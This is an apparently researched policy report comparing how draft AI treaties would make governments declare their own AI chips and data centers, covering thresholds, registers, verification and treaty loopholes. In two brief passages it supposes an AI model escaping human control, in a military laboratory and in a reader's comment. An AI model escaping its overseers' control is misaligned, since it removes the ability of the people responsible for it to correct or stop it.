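# How draft international AI treaties treat government-owned data centers and chips

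## Background: counting AI chips by treaty, and who owns them

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under most of these drafts, states would check each other's compliance by counting AI chips, locating them and finding out what they are being used for. Private companies own most of these chips, but governments also own some through ministries, armed forces, intelligence services and national laboratories. Some drafts would require a government to report its own chips to other states, while others would only require it to regulate the companies on its territory.

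### Why drafters count chips

Developers train a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

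That much arithmetic needs specialized hardware. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, 2,000 H100s would finish the example in about three months, while 16 would take 31 years. This is the main reason a treaty can leave small holdings alone and still cover the runs its drafters worry about.

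Chips differ in speed, so drafters convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Many drafts also set a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run must be monitored or is forbidden. The European Union's AI Act already includes a training threshold in law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

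Inspectors can use a chip count to identify where someone could exceed the training threshold, but not whether anyone has, because the same cluster can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. To find out, they need evidence of how the chips were used, such as records from the machines. The threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations.

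Chips are still easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy code and data at almost no cost, and researchers carry ideas in their heads. A chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars and comes from a short supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Chips also need a building with power and cooling to run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A load that large is hard to hide from satellites and utility records, though a few hundred chips are much easier to hide.

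The US government already tracks and rations chips for its own purposes. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license. That week the Commerce Department tightened the rules further by extending them to overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had placed few H200 orders while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If that industry does catch up, other states will learn less from sales records about what China holds and depend more on what its government reports.

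### States that bind themselves and states that regulate firms

A Party is a state that has joined a treaty and is bound by it. In the drafts discussed here, a Party's first duty is often to make a declaration, a formal report to the other Parties or an international agency of what it holds and where. In an inspection, outsiders visit a site and compare it with the declaration. Parties can also use national technical means, the usual arms-control term for a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence. They can use these without the monitored state's permission. These tools work well for finding large buildings with large power lines, but they reveal little about what the computers inside are working on.

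How much weight inspections and satellites have to carry depends on who is making the promise, and about what.

Some treaties place obligations on a state's own conduct. Under the New START treaty of 2010, for example, the United States and Russia each gave the other data on the missiles and bombers that its own forces held. The government making the declaration is also the one being checked. If the defense ministry wants to hide something, the official who signs the declaration works for the same government, and no domestic authority has both the power and the motive to expose it, so the other Parties have to question the declaration themselves.

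In the other kind, a state promises to regulate firms. It passes a law requiring companies to report their large clusters and training runs to a ministry, which can demand records, send auditors and fine companies that don't comply. The other Parties need to know whether the state enforces this law, which is a question about courts and budgets as much as hardware. But the promise doesn't cover the state's own computing. A government could police every company in its territory, comply with the treaty's wording, and still use an army data center to train the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent.

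Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each Party declares its own chemical weapons and also reports on its civilian chemical industry. An AI treaty could similarly have one article for government-owned compute (AI chips and data centers that a state body owns) and another for companies.

### Four ways to treat government-owned compute

Drafters have four options. The sample wordings in this table are inventions, to show the differences; none comes from an actual draft.

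| Option | Sample wording | Must a Party declare an army cluster of 5,000 chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Name it | "Each Party shall declare all AI chips held by its ministries, armed forces and intelligence services." | Yes, in so many words |
| Cover it through a jurisdiction clause | "Each Party shall declare all large AI clusters within its jurisdiction." | Yes, because ownership makes no difference |
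| Exclude it | "This agreement does not apply to systems that a Party develops for national defense." | No |
| Leave it unmentioned | "Each Party shall require developers to report large training runs." | Open to dispute |

A jurisdiction clause is a duty that covers everything within a state's legal control, whoever owns it. It keeps the text short and avoids a list of agencies that would go out of date when a government reorganized them. The political risk is that an official who would never sign a clause naming "intelligence services" might sign the general one and later argue that it was never meant to cover secret facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this by covering weapons that a Party "owns or possesses" as well as weapons in any place under its jurisdiction or control.

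If a treaty excludes sensitive government facilities, whether it covers a data center depends on how that data center is classified. Proposals with this exclusion usually use the term "civilian AI" for all AI except what is built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence. Someone has to decide whether a given data center is civilian, and in most cases it will be the government that benefits from the answer.

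If a draft treaty doesn't specify whether it covers government-owned data centers and chips, readers have to fall back on general rules. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and read treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. These rules may not settle whether an army is a "developer". If the treaty exists to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, its purpose suggests that an army counts, but the context may suggest otherwise if every other article is about licenses and corporate fines. Two states could sign in good faith with opposite interpretations. Silence is also poor evidence of what the drafters wanted, since they may have decided to leave armies out, assumed armies were included, or overlooked the question.

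A single draft can also mix the options. For example, its article forbidding dangerous training might name the military, while its reporting article covers only companies. The military would then be bound by the ban but have no duty to show that it was complying, so the ban and the reporting duty need to be read separately.

### The texts compared

Five texts cover the main designs:

- Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 that would place a worldwide cap on the computation used to train a model.
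- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, put a draft treaty against superintelligence online in 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI followed in November 2025 with a longer draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, in which Parties would declare their chip clusters.
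- Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading the AI company OpenAI, proposed in May 2023 an agency for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material.
- Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 an international body that would certify how well each state regulates civilian AI.

The last two propose institutions and contain no treaty articles. None of the five came out of a negotiation between states. Researchers, campaigners and, in OpenAI's case, company executives wrote them. No defense ministry had to approve the wording, so the writers had more freedom than negotiators do, but the wording does not show what a defense ministry would accept.

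### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the governments with the most AI chips were talking to each other about AI, but not about these draft treaties. In September, the US and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and a few days later the White House and AI companies reached a voluntary accord. In November, the US and Chinese presidents reached an understanding on military AI. Going by their published or reported terms, none of the three requires a state to declare chips, whether its own or anyone else's.

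TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump ordered US agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official correspondence. In US statements since then, the term has covered AI in general, while in the treaty drafts superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. An American "SI dialogue" is therefore not evidence that the US government has taken up the subject of the treaty drafts.

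The September agreement began as an American proposal. After meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). This is similar to the argument for chip declarations, but his proposal covered incidents rather than chips.

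Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. The next day, the two governments published what they had agreed. One of the eight items on the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI. Under it, the two sides would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the Chinese statement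 on the visit "light on details".

The wording on incidents is an example of the fourth option in the table. Neither government specified whose incidents count. If a model escaped control in a military laboratory, the government responsible could use the channel to send a warning, but the published terms would not require it to do so, or to reveal how many chips the laboratory had. The American version of the text is nearly the same. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointed out that the arrangements are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Bessent's plans for the dialogue fit that description. In a speech on November 10, covered in The Straits Times'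 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command.

The White House accord of September 29 covers only companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to maintain robust internal controls over their systems and to bring in outside auditors. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interprets the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also describes the standards as voluntary. TechSpot found no stated penalty for a company that falls short,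 and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump said he had signed "as president", but the duties TechSpot describes all fall on the companies. The accord is weaker than treaties in which a state promises to regulate firms, because the US government has promised nothing to other states. No reported term requires Nvidia to account for its chip sales, though its signature might suggest some interest in where the chips go.

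The November understanding does cover government AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. His account, as reported by AsiaOne, is unclear about scope, referring first to "any military decisions" and in the next sentence only to "major military actions". A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. A precedent is the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Lonergan mentions in connection with the September talks. Both agreements govern who makes decisions, so an army could comply with any number of chips, and counting them would not show whether it had.

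The kind of treaty the drafters want would need far more than this from both governments, and in Shenzhen the two presidents differed even on the general idea. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

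## The 2023 compute-cap treaty: military development named, state reporting left vague

Miotti and Wasil's draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, is the oldest of the five texts to have treaty articles. They published it in November 2023 as a template for governments. It has fourteen articles in a few pages, and when Wasil posted the wording online in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, he invited others to strengthen it. Its central ban explicitly mentions the military. However, its chip-reporting requirement doesn't specify whose chips must be reported, how many, or to whom, so a government could agree to keep its military under the cap without knowing what it would have to report.

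### The ban on military systems

The treaty sets two thresholds based on the computation needed to develop a system. Article II commits each Party to prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Systems between that threshold and the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP stay legal, but "any entity" that builds or uses one must show that it follows appropriate safeguards, such as outside audits. Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence "for civilian or military purposes", regardless of how much computation they take.

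These limits are low. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be about six times the cap. On the same assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in about a month. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared several proposals and found that drafts for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than national laws do. Miotti and Wasil's 10²¹ was the lowest they listed. Parties would review the cap in Geneva at least once a year to keep up with better training methods.

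On an ordinary reading, "civilian or military" covers everything. The ban would apply to an intelligence service or a national laboratory outside the armed forces, because either would count as civilian. Proposals limited to "civilian AI" use "civilian" more narrowly, to exclude such bodies.

Miotti and Wasil are less careful with the verb, using "prohibit" for both a state's own conduct and that of private persons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each Party undertakes never to develop or possess chemical weapons itself, and a separate article requires it to prohibit private persons from doing so. A government whose army broke the compute cap might argue that it had prohibited the training run and the army had disobeyed. That argument would probably fail, since international law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, but a direct promise not to build such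 systems would rule it out.

The ban also covers "possession and use" of models trained above the cap. An army that downloaded such a model would be in breach as soon as it stored a copy, and the treaty has no exception for models that already exist. Two or three H100s can run a 70-billion-parameter model, and an inventory of large clusters would not reveal so few chips. The reporting duty can therefore support the ban on development but not the ban on possession.

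### What Article V requires a state to report

Under Article V, each Party would "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware". The article doesn't mention the military or specify that the hardware must be under the Party's jurisdiction. Miotti and Wasil include such a limit in Article XI, on regulating developers, with the phrase "under said State Party's jurisdiction".

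There is a good case that the reports required by Article V must cover government-owned compute. They are meant to check a ban that applies to armies, which they could not do if they left out army data centers. Article V also requires a procedure that can detect "any undeclared or secret facilities", and a government can run a secret data center more easily than a company can, since it doesn't need investors or customers. But Miotti and Wasil wrote "military" twice in Article II and left it out of Article V, so a defense ministry could claim that the difference was deliberate. The inclusive reading is stronger, but if two Parties disagreed, under Article XII they would only have to negotiate or choose another peaceful way to settle the dispute, and the treaty gives no court or agency the power to decide.

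Even a government that accepted the inclusive reading would have trouble deciding what to report. Miotti and Wasil define "advanced hardware" as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold, but a single H100 could pass 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. MIRI's *Summary* of its own later draft estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer might pass the same figure within a year. The definition therefore excludes very little, and what a government must report depends on the word "large", which the treaty does not quantify.

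The number of chips that counts as "large" determines how quickly an unreported cluster could reach the 10²⁴ cap. MIRI's draft sets its line at 16 H100-equivalents. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief from Miotti's organization, ControlAI, would require licenses for data centers above 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s. A ministry would need about five years to reach the cap with a cluster just under MIRI's line, and nine or ten months with one just under ControlAI's. If the ministry's lawyers decided that "large" meant 5,000 chips, its biggest unreported cluster could reach the cap in six days.

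A smaller problem, which negotiators could fix in one line, is how the treaty counts operations. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Under a literal reading, much of the arithmetic in a modern training run would not count towards the cap.

Miotti and Wasil cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose article on declaring state holdings is much clearer than their draft treaty's language on state reporting.

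| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article III | Compute-cap treaty, Article V |
|---|---|---|
| Whose holdings | Weapons the state owns or possesses, and any in places under its jurisdiction or control | Not specified |
| Minimum size | None: any chemical weapons count | "Large concentrations", undefined |
| Detail | Precise location, total quantity and inventory | "Amount and locations" |
| Recipient | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | "Relevant international authorities" |
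| Deadline | 30 days after the convention takes effect for that state | None |

State reports lack a recipient partly because the treaty could take effect before the agency meant to verify compliance exists. Article VI commits the Parties to negotiate in good faith towards creating that international agency, but the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it, even if neither state had a large data center. If the United States joined later, the treaty would bind it 30 days after it ratified. It would then owe a report, with no set deadline, to an authority that might not exist, and it would not have to identify which sites its armed forces ran.

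In Article V, the Parties recognize "the need" for a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate inside a Party's borders, and they promise to negotiate one. Until they agree on it, a state could turn evaluators away from an army data center and still comply, as long as it kept negotiating in good faith.

The same article requires "comprehensive verification" of the hardware at declared sites, to confirm that nobody is using it to exceed the cap. Researchers are still developing the tools for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the several other international proposals it examined all relied on technology not yet fit for the purpose, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Miotti and Wasil seem to have expected the difficulty, since their preamble supports research into monitoring methods that protect privacy.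 An army would want those methods most, because an ordinary inspection could expose what else its computers do.

The vague reporting duty also weakens the exit clause. A Party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. This wording closely follows the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires three months' notice. Six months would give the other Parties time to respond, but they would first need to know where the departing state kept its chips. With 1,000 H100s, that state could reach five or six times the compute cap in six months.

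### Reporting dangerous work

Article II would separately require each Party to report to the United Nations Security Council any "individual or group" it suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. The phrase fits a rogue company or a criminal network better than a foreign defense ministry, though a ministry is arguably a group. A bigger difficulty is that China and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto action against its own program.

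Article VIII is broader. It would set up a hotline between national leaders and commit each Party to report evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected noncompliance, with no exception for its own armed forces. Each Party would also open a channel for "civilian" AI developers, who would have to share what they knew about dangerous capabilities. Military laboratories would have no matching duty. This may be because a government can order its own laboratories to report, but other states would learn of the dangers only if the laboratories reported up the chain of command and the government passed the information on.

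The treaty offers only whistleblower protection to a researcher in an army laboratory who thinks the government is hiding something. Its definition of a whistleblower covers "any individual", which would include soldiers and intelligence staff. They could report to their own state, the offender in this case, or to a trusted international body, which the Parties might not have created yet. Each state would decide what protection was "appropriate". The treaty doesn't override secrecy laws, so a government could prosecute the researcher for disclosing classified information while claiming to protect whistleblowers in general.

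Article IV might do more than any of these channels to make a government examine its own programs. Each Party would prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly, to show that it could detect dangerous AI development and stop it quickly, for example by halting a training run as it crossed the cap. The article has no military exception, so a government that took it seriously would need to know where its armed forces trained models and who could switch the machines off, though it would not have to share that information.

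### Stated and inferred reasons

To justify the treaty, the preamble compares the danger of AI to nuclear war and pandemics, and attributes it to both uncontrolled systems and human misuse. It does not directly explain why the ban should cover militaries. The closest it comes is committing the Parties to prevent races "between countries and between corporations", since a ban that bound only companies would not stop a race between countries.

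One reader made the argument about uncontrolled systems more directly in a comment on *International treaty for global compute caps*. The commenter argued that nobody should have an exemption, because an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether OpenAI, the US military or an international body built it. The commenter was criticizing MAGIC, an international laboratory that Miotti and Wasil had proposed alongside a compute cap in an earlier policy paper, *Taking control* (2023). The treaty contains no exemption for MAGIC or anyone else. The comment supports a ban that covers armies, but it doesn't show that armies should have to disclose their chip holdings to rivals.

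The treaty's opening lines on a catastrophe "visited upon all humankind" adapt the NPT's lines on nuclear war, and its promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race echoes a similar promise in the NPT. Miotti and Wasil set the same cap for every state instead of copying the NPT's central bargain, under which five states may keep their nuclear weapons while all other Parties give them up. The uniform cap makes the ban stricter for the leading military powers than the nuclear model would have been.

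Miotti and Wasil offer no separate argument for making states report their own hardware. The most likely reason is that, in a race, a government will hesitate to hold its army back if it can't see whether a rival is doing the same. That fits the preamble well. The drafters may not have deliberately chosen transparency over military secrecy, though. Article V is brief, perhaps only because they left the hard part to negotiators, which would be reasonable in a template.

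### TAISC and *A Narrow Path*

Miotti and Wasil's compute-cap treaty drew on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a blueprint by Tolga Bilge from earlier in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, TAISC would reserve all training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and forbid training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. TAISC is stricter on national programs than the compute-cap treaty but allows larger training runs. A country could train a model at 5 × 10²³ FLOP under the compute-cap treaty, with safeguards, but would have to leave it to the joint laboratory under TAISC. The compute-cap treaty would prohibit anyone from training a 10²⁵ FLOP model, while TAISC would let the joint laboratory build one.

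If only one laboratory in the world may exceed 10²³ FLOP, a defense ministry presumably may not. But the thresholds apply to models, and they don't settle whether a government would have to declare the chips it owns. A related open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for thresholds on "any given AI model", with no exception for military models, and for a commission to monitor compliance. Its outline of the commission also leaves open what states would have to report to it.

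Miotti and Bilge then worked together with Dave Kasten and James Newport on *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass laws and set up their own regulators. International institutions would follow, to keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or "rogue development" by states and non-state groups. The plan therefore treats governments as possible violators as well as regulators, and a system meant to stop a rogue state could hardly leave out that state's own data centers. But this is an aim for the institutions, which could pursue it by requiring states to declare military chips or by other means, such as national technical means.

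ControlAI's brief on national regulators focuses more on companies. The regulator would make sure that "companies" followed safety rules, and it would issue licenses for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, running large data centers and building applications on licensed models. The brief does not mention armed forces. The data center license fits them poorly, because it requires operators to check who their customers are, which makes sense for a company renting out computers but not for an army that is its own customer. Still, the brief sets no limit on who owns the data center, so the license could be read as covering military ones. The brief proposes domestic law, so its focus on companies is natural and is weak evidence that ControlAI has given up on binding armies by treaty.

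## Drafts prohibiting superintelligence: every large cluster in a state's jurisdiction

Miotti and Wasil's compute-cap treaty would require governments to report "large concentrations" of chips, but it doesn't specify how large, by what date or to whom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) specifies all three. Four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the draft, released it in November 2025 and have since revised it. Under Article V, each Party would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction to a new organization, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). None of the fifteen articles exempts a cluster because a government owns it.

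### What a state promises about its own training runs

Article I separates two duties that Miotti and Wasil covered with the single verb "prohibit". Each Party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence itself, and it prevents anyone else within its borders and jurisdiction from doing so.

The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so Article IV sets its limits in FLOP. According to MIRI's summary, a signatory may not conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect counts as post-training, so an army that had downloaded an open model could adapt it only within the lower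 limit.

A government may train a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but it must first give the CTB the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. CTB staff would study the data under supervision, at the training site if necessary. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present, would then each have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The CTB could also ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and pause the run if the model's behavior looked worrying. In their notes, Scher and colleagues include classified data among the material that CTB staff must not leak, which suggests that they expected some of these runs to belong to governments.

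Article II presumes that any AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence unless the CTB has authorized it, so a ministry could not exceed them even for a harmless purpose, such as building a better translation system. A Party that discovers a run over the limits must also report it to the CTB and stop it, and the text makes no exception for runs by the Party's own army.

The exceptions in Article IV depend on the activity, regardless of the owner. The CTB may authorize larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if its Director-General considers them safe and neither the US nor China objects. An army hospital could apply on the same terms as a civilian one. Defense is not a listed purpose, though a government might seek approval for a military project under "other activities" that the Director-General deems safe.

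### How the agreement reaches government clusters

Article V requires each Party to ensure that all covered chip clusters within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. Like the compute-cap treaty, it does not mention armies or intelligence services, but other parts of this agreement strongly suggest that it covers their clusters too.

The list of examples after the definition of a covered chip cluster ends with "every supercomputer", and governments own many of the largest supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 processors of roughly the H100's class, and the US government uses it to simulate nuclear weapons. The definition of an AI chip also includes hardware built for other work if someone could effectively repurpose it, so an intelligence service that used its graphics chips only for breaking codes would still have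 to declare them. Article VII confirms that the agreement covers government clusters. It allows less intrusive checks at clusters that are sensitive for national security, which would make little sense if the agreement excluded them.

Scher and colleagues give the risk of government cheating as the reason for these provisions, and they name covert, state-backed projects inside member countries as one way the agreement could fail. They don't explain why they chose a general clause over a list of agencies. The most likely reason is brevity, since "all" already includes the army, but a negotiator could easily add the words "whoever owns them" to prevent later arguments.

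### Why the line is at 16 chips

The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits and depends on how long someone with undeclared chips would need to reach each one. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the calculation in its notes on an earlier version of Article V, and the later agreement repeats it.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers (FP8), twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. The drafters assume that a training run achieves half the 8-bit speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²² operations would take about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long. The last column applies the same assumptions to a cluster of 2,000 chips.

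| Limit | What applies above it | 16 H100s reach it in | 2,000 H100s reach it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report and approval | 7.3 days | 84 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 6 days |

The earlier estimate of five years for a ministry just under this line, given for the compute-cap treaty, assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent of peak speed. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed and better utilization adds another quarter, which shortens the estimate to two years. The two-year figure is safer for planning. The agreement also counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer that uses 8-bit arithmetic can compute faster but can't perform more operations within the limits.

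The drafters consider two years slow enough to make cheating "somewhat impractical", though a patient government might still find it worthwhile. They had practical reasons for not setting the threshold lower. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. The drafters think 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

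The threshold for declaring a cluster has already been raised once. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a draft that set it at eight H100-equivalents. It may have to be lowered again. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, equal protection would require a threshold of about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. The agreement therefore also restricts research into AI methods. If that restriction failed, the duty to declare would extend beyond data centers to ordinary offices, including government offices.

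Other proposals would leave more government compute unregulated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. It reports that Miotti would regulate clusters starting at 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. A ministry with 500 H100s would be over Miotti's threshold but under Aguirre's. It would have more than thirty times the capacity that the MIRI team would allow to go undeclared.

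In May, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) identified a gap in limits set only in operations per second. Nvidia's older A100 is about a third as fast as the H100 but can carry the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Fifty A100s can therefore stay just under the speed of 16 H100s while holding three times as much memory. That would help someone training one model across many small sites, because each site could hold a larger part of the model and would exchange less data with the others. The proposed remedy was a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. By November, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) was using a version of the MIRI definition with both limits. Under the memory limit, an agency with 17 A100s of 80 gigabytes each would have to declare them.

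Splitting up a cluster does not exempt it either, because chips count together if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Three eight-chip servers in one building are a covered cluster even if three different agencies own them.

### What goes into the register

Article V restricts where large clusters may be. Inspectors must be able to reach them, and the suggested test is whether a team could get to any cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Parties must not spread chips over too many places to monitor, and the CTB can ask for further consolidation. Parties should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. These rules would inconvenience a company but could cause much more trouble for an army, since a remote base or a warship might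 fail the airport test, and command centers often mix many kinds of hardware in one secure room.

Each Party then has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. For every cluster, the register gives:

- the location
- the type and quantity of chips
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
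- the interconnects, which are the links between the chips

Interconnects matter because large training runs need much faster links than answering users' questions does. Serial numbers let inspectors check that the chips at a site are the declared ones and that the same set isn't being shown at two sites. The phrase "where available" is a weak point because a government could remove the markings from its chips and then say it had nothing to list.

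The register does not record a cluster's owner or purpose, so a state would not have to identify a cluster as belonging to its intelligence service, although an address inside a military base would still reveal a military or intelligence link.

The Party must file an accurate update at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the CTB to approve. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a Party can move chips first, then notify the CTB and the Executive Council that directs it as soon as practicable. The agreement doesn't define "security reasons", so a defense ministry would have some discretion in using this exception, but the CTB would still check afterwards that the transfer happened as reported.

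Broken or surplus chips must be destroyed under supervision, and they count as functional until the CTB has arranged certification of their destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. Armed forces routinely destroy sensitive equipment, so without this rule a ministry could report a thousand chips as scrapped and keep using them.

The CTB could check the register against production records, because Article VI would have it coordinate the tracking of new AI chips from the factory to their installation in a declared cluster. A plant that it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Article VI makes no exception for factories that a state owns or that make chips only for its military. If the production records listed 2,400 chips sent to a ministry whose registered clusters held a total of 2,000, the CTB would know to ask about the other 400.

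Companies and ministries would keep ownership of their chips under the same clauses of the agreement. According to the notes to Article V, a large private data center can stay where it is, in private hands, as long as it accepts monitoring. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes with fair compensation.

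### A defense ministry with 2,000 H100s

Suppose a defense ministry keeps 2,000 H100s in one building on an army base. They come in 250 servers of eight, which would draw about 2.6 megawatts at the rating of 10.2 kilowatts per server given in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The cluster has 125 times the capacity that could go undeclared. Counting from the day the agreement takes effect, and supposing that the army later moves some of the chips, the state's calendar would look like this:

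| Day | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Observe the training limits from now on; give notice of any move |
| 120 | File the first register: the base's location, 2,000 H100s, their serial numbers, and the links within and between the 250 servers |
| 210 | File an updated register |
| 226 | Give notice of a plan to move 400 chips to a second base on day 240, and wait for CTB approval |
| 300 | File an update showing 1,600 chips at the first base and 400 at the second |
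| Any day a chip fails | Keep it on the register until the CTB has certified its destruction |
| Before any run above 10²² FLOP | Submit code, data and estimated FLOP, then obtain both inspectors' written approval |

The requirement in the last row would probably cause the most trouble. At full use, this cluster passes 10²² FLOP in 84 minutes, so almost any serious training job would need American and Chinese signatures. The ministry could still run existing models without asking permission for each use, although the CTB would monitor how it used the chips.

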